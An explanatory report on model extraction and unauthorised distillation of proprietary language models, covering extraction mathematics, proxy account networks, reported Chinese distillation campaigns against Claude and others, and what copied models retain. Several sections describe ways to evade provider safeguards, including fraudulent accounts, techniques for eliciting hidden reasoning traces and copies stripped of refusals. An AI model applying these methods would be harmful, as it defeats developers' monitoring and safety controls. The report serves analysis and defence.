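# Model extraction: how copied AI systems could be used for cyberattacks and commercial gain

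## What model extraction is and what counts as a copy

Model extraction means copying a proprietary AI model, or some of its abilities, without the owner's permission. The copier usually sends the model many requests and trains a second model on the answers. Academic researchers have worked on the problem for about a decade, at first with small programs that read handwritten digits or rated borrowers. Governments took it up in 2026, after American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of copying their language models on a large scale. One worry is that a competitor could sell abilities it did not pay to develop. The other is that a copy could help people break into computer systems, because it may lack the original's safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans).

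### Why answers carry information about a model

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that runs them. The owner of a proprietary model keeps that file on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a request, and the servers run the model and return an answer. The customer pays by the request or by the length of the text and never receives the weights. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

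Selling answers while keeping the model secret is harder than it sounds, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that takes *d* facts about a case (a borrower's age, income and so on) and returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x stands for the facts, w for the *d* weights the model gives them, and β for a constant. An outsider chooses x and pays to receive p, the model's answer, so each query gives him one equation in the unknown w and β. With *d* + 1 well-chosen queries, he can solve for all of them. For a model with 50 inputs, that means 51 queries.

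Nobody can solve a large language model like this, but its answers still contain statistical information about it, because each one is a sample from the model's probability distribution over possible texts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) considers a copier who trains a new model on *n* independent answers. Under standard assumptions, the bound on the gap between the new model's performance on those answers and its performance on fresh ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving this bound takes four times as many answers. A single request gives the provider little evidence of copying, because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *DistillGuard*, a query meant for copying looks the same as a legitimate one.

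### Intrusion, calculation and imitation

People use the word "theft" for quite different acts, and much of the confusion in the public argument comes from that.

Someone can steal a model's weights through a break-in or an insider, which gives them an exact copy. Prosecutors are most familiar with the insider route. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, though trade secrets are a broader category than weights.

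Someone can instead calculate a model's parameters from its answers, as in the logistic regression above, without breaking into any system. This method can recover all the parameters of a small model, but so far it has recovered only a fragment of those in a large one.

Someone can also imitate a model's behaviour without copying its parameters, through distillation. One model, the teacher, produces answers, and another, the student, trains on them to respond similarly. The student has its own weights and often a different size and design. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), distillation has made traditional break-ins unnecessary for anyone who wants only selected abilities. The group, which tracks hackers for Google, saw frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers during 2025, but no direct attacks on frontier models by known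 state-backed groups.

Nearly all of the dispute of 2026 concerns imitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the White House memorandum that Axios covered, and the September advisory in which, as CyberScoop reported, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "systematic extraction" all allege distillation. Whether a copy keeps its safeguards, how well it hacks and what a competitor can earn from it are also questions about distilled models. Surrogates, which are copies used to rehearse attacks against the original, are mostly distilled too. Intrusions carried out with open-weight models involve weights that the maker gave away, whatever that maker had trained on. Warnings about spies and insiders concern the weights. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed imitation by distillation separately from what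 he called the perennial methods of theft and espionage. Others use the terms more loosely. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms, as does Google. This does little harm for language models today, but it leaves no separate term for calculation.

### Accuracy and fidelity

How good is a copy? Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two measures that earlier work had tended to mix. Write O(x) for the original's answer to a question x, C(x) for the copy's answer, and y for the correct one. Then, for questions drawn from some chosen set:

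accuracy = Pr[C(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[C(x) = O(x)]

Accuracy is the share of questions the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share where it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong.

Suppose an original model and three copies take a ten-question multiple-choice test. The original answers questions 1 to 8 correctly and misses 9 and 10. Copy A gives the same ten answers as the original. Copy B gets 1 to 9 right and misses 10, but picks a different wrong option than the original. Copy C misses 1 and 2 and gets the rest right.

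| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy | Same answer as the original | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 80% | – | – |
| Copy A | 10 shared, 8 correct | 80% | 10 | 100% |
| Copy B | 9 | 90% | 8 | 80% |
| Copy C | 8 | 80% | 6 | 60% |

Copy B is the best of these models but a less faithful replica than copy A. Copy C has the same test score as the original but disagrees with it on four in ten questions, so a matching score is poor evidence that a copy is faithful.

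The result also depends on which questions one asks. A student can agree with its teacher on everyday requests but disagree on unusual ones, so Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on realistic cases and on inputs picked at random from everything the model could accept. Jagielski and colleagues call agreement on every possible input functional equivalence. An identical set of weights is a stricter standard, and for many kinds of network it cannot be recovered from answers alone. In a common type, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the network's behaviour, so no quantity of answers will reveal which version the owner has. Even functional equivalence is out of reach in some cases. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks for which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. A real trained model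 may be easier to copy, but these worst cases show that no general method can guarantee functional equivalence with a reasonable number of queries.

Fidelity is hard to define for language models, since two correct proofs may not share a sentence. Most comparisons rely on benchmark scores, which measure accuracy but do not show where an ability came from. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted in October 2026 that similar outputs do not establish that one company trained on another's responses. Two strong models will often agree because both are right. Shared odd mistakes would be better evidence, though common training data could produce those too. In this report, a copied model is one whose maker trained it to a material extent on answers from another developer's model without permission. A suspected copy is a model that someone has accused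 of being copied in this way, but for which the size of the contribution is unknown.

### From simple classifiers to language models

Early extraction attacks were quick. Tramèr and colleagues set up models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine-learning service, and then attacked them as an outside customer would. Copying a digit-reading model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree, which works like a flow chart of questions, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes on BigML. Both copies matched their targets on every input the team tried. The attacks relied on the precise confidence values that the services returned with each answer, so the natural defence was to leave those out. Extraction then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model it still produced copies that agreed with the target more than 99% of the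 time.

Neural networks were harder to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues could recover a functionally equivalent network from its answers alone, but only if it had two layers and the API returned numbers at very high precision. For larger networks, they trained a copy on the target's answers. One target was an image classifier that its owner had built from a billion private images, and the attackers drew on a public collection of 1.3 million. Their approach needed about a sixteenth as many queries as earlier training-based attacks.

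*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack that calculates part of a commercial language model. It exploits the shape of the model's last layer, which at each step multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix W to get *l* scores, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than *l* (4,096 to 8,192 versus 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA models), the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. As an attacker collects more lists of scores, the number of independent lists rises until it reaches *h* and then stops. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, the correct value of *h*. The same lists also reveal W, up to a mathematical transformation that the attacker cannot undo.

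Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars. For gpt-3.5-turbo they worked out only the width, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI had approved the work, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method was the first to extract exact parameters from models of this kind, though it recovered a relatively small part of them. Older techniques for extracting whole networks did not work on language models because they need inputs that are smoothly adjustable numbers, and language models take words. Language models also contain components the techniques cannot handle, have APIs that round the outputs, and are orders of magnitude larger.

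Imitation avoids all of this. By 2023 several teams had trained small open models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, on answers from proprietary APIs. Such efforts have grown in scale since 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a rise in attempts over that year, and in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with its Claude models. That many exchanges can give a competitor some of Claude's skills, whereas 650 queries were enough to recover Amazon's digit reader completely.

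### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Distillation is an ordinary engineering method that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Google sells tools for it to cloud customers, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate in its complaint. The US agencies also acknowledge in their advisory that it is a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

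The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large American developers, has made the most careful attempt to distinguish authorised from adversarial distillation. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a licence that allows it. The developer can then train the student on the teacher's probabilities or internal activations as well as its text. Adversarial distillation, in the Forum's account, typically involves covert or indirect access, uses only the teacher's outputs, and often breaks the provider's terms of use. The Forum also concedes that every collection method it describes has innocent uses. For instance, a person who asks a model to grade an essay and explain the grade could be a schoolteacher or could be collecting training data.

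The technique alone therefore can't separate extraction from legitimate use, so the distinction rests on permission and deception. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms require its consent to do so. Anthropic also alleges the use of fraudulent accounts and proxy services, which resell access and hide the user's identity, to get around its refusal to sell in China.

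Distillation can break a provider's terms without involving deception. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen model on them. The researchers published what they had done. Whether OpenAI's terms allowed it depends on whether a university's improved Qwen counts as a competing product, which is a question of contract, not espionage. The Forum tends to call everyone who distills without permission a "malicious actor", but a company that breaks the terms to build a better office assistant poses a very different danger from a gang that wants a hacking tool.

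The Chinese replies mostly defend the technique. Officials told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation was standard practice, but said they were open to acting against real intellectual-property theft. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made much the same defence in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Distillation is standard practice, but that is somewhat beside the point, since the accusers object to the false accounts and the broken terms of service. The accusers, though, overreach when they call distillation theft as though that were settled. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and IBTimes UK observed that the allegations chiefly concern breaches of service agreements that no court proceedings have established.

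### Who wants a copy, and for what

A rival laboratory wants a model that is accurate at commercially valuable skills, without the original's mistakes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is reusing the result of an expensive query. The American model solves a hard problem once, and its answer is then used repeatedly to train local systems. The rival doesn't have to be a large company, and Google's analysts give the example of a competitor imitating a model that another firm has tuned for financial analysis.

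State agencies want a capability that no foreign supplier can monitor or switch off. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) finds that distilled models are already used or proposed for surveillance and for military and cyber operations, and traces some of the work on evading detection to researchers affiliated with the army and the defence industry. An agency can get a copied model from a domestic company instead of copying one itself, and if the company has released the weights, the agency can download them without asking.

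The Forum expects anyone planning intrusions to seek coding skill without refusals, but training a student model takes computing power and some expertise, and criminals have easier options. Google's analysts found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, ran on commercial APIs, whose safeguards its operators had bypassed, and open-source tools.

Some resellers profit by selling access to the original model and never build a copy. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' traffic with that of unrelated customers. Other resellers might sell the copy as an imitation product, a use that RAND's *Model Extraction* lists. Tramèr and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that extraction is profitable whenever making the copy costs less than continuing to buy the original's answers.

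Fidelity matters most to someone who wants to practise on a copy before attacking the original or a service built on it. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. The attacker needs the copy to make the same errors as the original, so a copy that corrected them would be less useful.

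## How a model's answers are collected and used to train a rival

A developer can use a competitor's model for several of the tasks involved in training its own. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four: generating practice material, writing out reasoning, cleaning data and grading the new model's attempts. News reports tend to describe only one. In their Reuters report on OpenAI's February 2026 complaint to Congress about DeepSeek, Seetharaman and Arámburo described distillation as an older model judging a newer one's answers. In the textbook version, the newer model learns to imitate the older one's answers. Anthropic accuses some laboratories of using both methods.

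### Getting access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a developer there usually gets its answers through a proxy service, which Anthropic and the US agencies also call a transfer station. The service's operator opens many accounts with an AI company and pools them. A customer sends a request to the operator's server, the server forwards it under one of the pooled accounts, and the answer comes back the same way. The AI company sees the operator's account and network address but has no direct evidence of the customer.

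Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operators who open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, or who use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses. They sell access fairly openly. CNAS found storefronts on Chinese shopping sites, including one with more than 50,000 sales of access to Claude, and servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. One operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation from July 2026, says a professional subscription sells for $12 instead of the official $100. An operator could charge that little by splitting one subscription among several people or paying with somebody else's card. By July 2026, Anthropic had blocked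 nearly 700,000 accounts in China.

Most customers of these proxy services are probably not copying anything. They want a coding assistant or a translator, but their requests make the copiers' requests harder to spot. Some operators also save their customers' exchanges with the models and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, so a laboratory can distil a model without sending it any requests. Anthropic also says that MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory, set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. Anthropic infers that the service is meant to harvest exchanges because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. The selection does suggest this, but an ordinary reseller might also stock only what its customers cannot buy elsewhere.

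Legitimate intermediaries can hide a copier too. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which offer many companies' models through one interface, use their own credentials instead of the customer's. If a copier spreads requests across several such routes, each company sees only part of the pattern. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that China-based companies do this deliberately, and that they save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

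### Choosing the questions

Copiers ask about skills the student model lacks, because more answers in areas where it already does well would add little. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted coding, the use of software tools, and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task step by step with little supervision. In a typical request, according to Anthropic, the copier told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asked for well-supported conclusions. Any customer might send that request, but the copying was apparent because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

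A laboratory can write these questions itself, have a model generate them, or reuse ones its customers have already asked. Xiaomi, the phone maker, allegedly saved people's conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to get training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one MiMo model for this purpose, because most of the replayed traffic arrived just as the trial was ending. Real conversations are useful because they contain the unclear, incomplete requests that a commercial model must handle, which an engineer would struggle to invent. They also contain customers' names, email addresses and company data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also fed users' conversations to Claude and relayed some live requests to it.

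Some companies had much narrower targets. According to the February account, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trades abroad as Z.ai, targeted hacking skills before it released its GLM 5.3 model.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

A saved question and its answer make a training example, but adding the reasoning trace makes it much better. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 25%, and the question is how the final price compares with the original. The answer is "the same". A student model trained on only those two words gets little information about how to reach the answer, and may learn to treat all such questions as trick questions. The trace would include the step 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00, which shows a method that also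 works for other percentages.

On harder problems, the trace may run to thousands of words and include failed attempts, checks and fresh starts. The student model can learn from these how a stronger model recovers when an approach fails, instead of having to learn it through expensive trial and error.

Providers hide a model's full reasoning traces to make copying harder, usually by showing the customer a summary, so copiers try to get the model to write out the full traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's model. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the traces.

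Anthropic says that one laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for drawing out Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the few that had worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek both got round its measures for hiding reasoning traces and recovered the full text.

A copier who cannot get the model's original reasoning trace can have the model write one for a finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did. This trace may not match how the model actually reached the answer. That probably matters less than it seems, because the student model can still learn from valid reasoning that leads to the right answer.

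### Cleaning the data

Raw answers contain mistakes, duplicates and refusals, which a student model trained on them will imitate, so developers check the answers first. They can check code automatically by running it against tests, and calculations by comparing the final result with a known one. Essays and legal opinions can't be checked this way, so developers have a strong model read them and remove or repair the weak parts.

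Copiers also use the teacher model to clean the data they collect. Over ten days in June 2026, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu passed Claude's captured reasoning back through Claude to tidy it up. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days, and says that most of them were for cleaning. A large campaign may therefore yield far fewer new answers than its total number of exchanges suggests. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to turn long, untidy conversations into cleaner ones, and to rebuild the software environments in which its customers had been working.

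Rivals can also use cleaning to look for answers that were altered on purpose. The US agencies advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make them less useful as training data. They also report that Chinese companies already run quality checks meant to catch these changes.

### Training on the answers

The student now trains on the cleaned examples. At each step a language model gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers measure how far the student is from reproducing the teacher's answer with a quantity called the loss. If x is the question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, then

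L = − Σ ln p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's answer so far. Each token adds nothing to the loss if p is 1 and a lot if p is near 0. Training adjusts the student's weights over many examples to reduce the loss.

For example, the teacher might answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Canberra". In this example, each word counts as one token, and before training the student gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra".

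| Teacher's token | Student's probability before | Loss before | Student's probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The bottom row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the losses. The student would have given exactly this answer one time in ten before training and about one time in three afterwards. "Canberra" accounts for 60% of the initial loss. The probabilities at each step must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "Canberra" leaves less for other words, including "Sydney".

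The copier sees only the word that the teacher picked. The teacher itself might have given Canberra 90%, Sydney 6%, Melbourne 3% and everything else 1%. Someone with full access to the teacher can train the student on all of those numbers, by replacing each term of the loss with

− Σ q(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The student then learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not. With text alone, both count as equally wrong.

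Hiding the probabilities slows a copier down but does not stop him. If he could collect endless answers to the same question, the text-only loss would average out to the full version. After 100 answers, though, his estimate of Sydney's 6% probability would still have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and that is for one position in one short answer. Full access gives him the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position in a single request. But training on text works between any two models, while matching probabilities directly is awkward unless teacher and student divide text into the same tokens.

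### Using the teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. In one common version, it answers the same question several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four attempts score 2, 5, 5 and 8 out of ten, the average is 5. Training pushes the attempt that scored 8 upwards in proportion to its 3-point lead over the average, and pushes the one that scored 2 downwards by the same amount. The two that scored 5 stay about as likely as before.

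The method needs a grader that can tell good work from bad. CNAS points out that anyone can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a program still has all its features after being converted to another programming language. A laboratory without such a model can use a competitor's. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to mark answers against a list of criteria.

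Training a student model on a teacher's grades leaves fewer traces than training it to imitate the teacher's answers. The teacher may return only a number, and the student never trains on the teacher's writing, so an outsider comparing the two models' prose might find no resemblance. The student also isn't limited to the teacher's own solutions. Where grading work is easier than producing it, the student could in principle become better at the work than the teacher.

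### The campaigns

Anthropic has published by far the most figures. The 16 million exchanges in its February post came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard and other outlets reported. Its September report covered seven laboratories but gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax.

| Disclosed | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests aimed at |
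|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe replies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
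| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning traces |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces, data cleaning, hacking skills |
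| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | training data from customers' conversations |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice. The June letter's figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day and the September report's to about 1.6 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have got better at finding it. At the peak, the traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to 850 requests per account per day, or about one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person could not keep up that rate, but a legitimate coding agent could.

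The number of exchanges is also an imprecise measure, since one may be a single line and another an afternoon's programming. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI put the supervised training set of DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that each laboratory's share would exceed that set by orders of magnitude, but this assumes that the three shares were roughly equal, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, Lambert's estimate would put its share at about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's training set. The comparison does work for MiniMax and Moonshot.

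In a 12 February memo, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI traced most of the adversarial activity it saw to China and a little to Russia, according to Caixin Global.

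In a joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than any of the companies. They name six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which they call by its foreign name) and say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work and think the Chinese government likely knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

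Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The two models could have contributed to later updates but not to the original R1, and both were released after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

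It is unclear whether Moonshot distilled Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable to develop its K3 model. The advisory repeats the charge. Yet two days after the advisory, Anthropic said the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese laboratories were aimed at Opus, a less advanced line of models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or preferred not to publish. Until somebody explains the difference, the claim about Fable deserves less trust than the broader finding that Moonshot distilled Claude.

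### How the companies say they know

To identify who is behind an account, the companies look for several clues that agree, because a laboratory in Beijing can use a false name and a Singapore address. In February Anthropic cited network addresses, technical data attached to each request, shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

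Anthropic caught MiniMax's extraction campaign while it was still running, and could compare its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction for drawing out reasoning. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), in the Brazilian business publication Exame, reports that this allowed Anthropic to treat them as one coordinated effort. Such evidence is important because some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which apparently used the same proxy networks. Assigning every request from an account to one company would make the totals wrong.

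Google has been more cautious in public and has not named the companies behind the attempts on Gemini.

This evidence mainly concerns who sent the requests. It is harder to show that the answers were used to train a particular model, and outsiders cannot check either step because the companies have published their conclusions but not the underlying records. Anthropic does say that Claude's reasoning helped to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The general suspicion has a little independent support. RTVI's summary mentions a February 2025 study in which researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they examined. Under intensive testing, Qwen identified itself as Claude almost a third of the time. However, a model could learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public internet, and the study came more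 than a year before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

### What the accused say

The companies have said little. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment on the February allegations, and that DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to OpenAI's allegations either. Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter.

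The Chinese government first replied directly on their behalf on 27 July, in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and any basis in law, and that Washington was applying a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none of them. The parallel is also imperfect, because DeepSeek, for one, released R1 under a licence that allows distillation. The ministry also cited how soon Chinese models appear after American ones as a sign of real ability. The short gap is poor evidence either way, because it could result from strong engineering or from copying by a company that can switch to a new teacher model within a day.

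After the joint advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026). Neither statement addressed the fraudulent accounts.

Some American companies share part of the ministry's worry. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, they asked policymakers not to confuse a standard development technique with unauthorised data collection.

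### Distillation in the open

Much of the Chinese distillation from American models is done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, published in November 2026. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the answers, and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported that they had trained a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents.

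These research projects follow much the same steps as the covert campaigns. The Shanghai team that trained Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1 selected its examples and had a second OpenAI model translate them. But the researchers named the source models in their papers, which at least lets the owners object, and they used far less data. The Shanghai project used 10,750 examples, compared with the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

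The documents also show distillation becoming an ordinary industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In a manufacturing policy published in January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies encouraged the technique to put cheaper AI into factories. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models in particular. This is consistent with the official assessment that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, which does not establish that it directed them.

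Chinese developers seem unsure where the limits are. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked the industry ministry in recent months how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output. The ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

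## What a copied model keeps and what it loses

A student model can pick up its teacher's skills without its refusals, so skills and safeguards need separate evidence. With skills, it is easy to credit the teacher with everything the student can do. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, avoid this by defining what the copier gains as a difference:

gain = U(student after training) − U(student before training)

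Here U is the score on the tasks the copier cares about. If a student scores 65% before training and 70% after, the copier has gained 5 points, even if the teacher also scores 70%. Some good answers add nothing to U, such as answers about grammar when the copier wants a higher score in medicine.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, the evidence suggested that copying a language model mostly gave disappointing results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, taken mostly from conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

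Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student got 20% right before training on ChatGPT's answers and 15% afterward. ChatGPT got 31%. Training on more of those answers brought little or no improvement in factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made the student worse.

The copied models had learned ChatGPT's writing style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also produced a list 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after. ChatGPT itself produced a list only 83% of the time when given the same prompts again. Crowd workers with little time or expertise often mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones.

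Copying worked better when it was narrower. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Starting with a larger base model also helped more than adding data. They argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text, and that a set of copied answers perhaps a thousandth of that size cannot replace it. They concluded that a company with a large lead in its base model had only moderate reason to worry about imitation. That was reasonable in 2023, when open base models were weak and the copied answers contained no long reasoning traces, but both conditions had changed by 2025.

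### Copying the reasoning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's R1 model to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained six smaller open models on them. This was authorised distillation because DeepSeek owned R1, but the smaller models learned from text alone, as they would if someone were copying R1 without permission. The text included R1's full reasoning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did best of the six on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. It scored 72.6%, while R1, which is about 21 times the Qwen model's size, scored 79.8%.

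To find out how much the teacher had contributed, the DeepSeek team also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's answers to imitate. It scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 training steps. Distillation therefore produced a score about 26 points higher than long and expensive training by trial and error.

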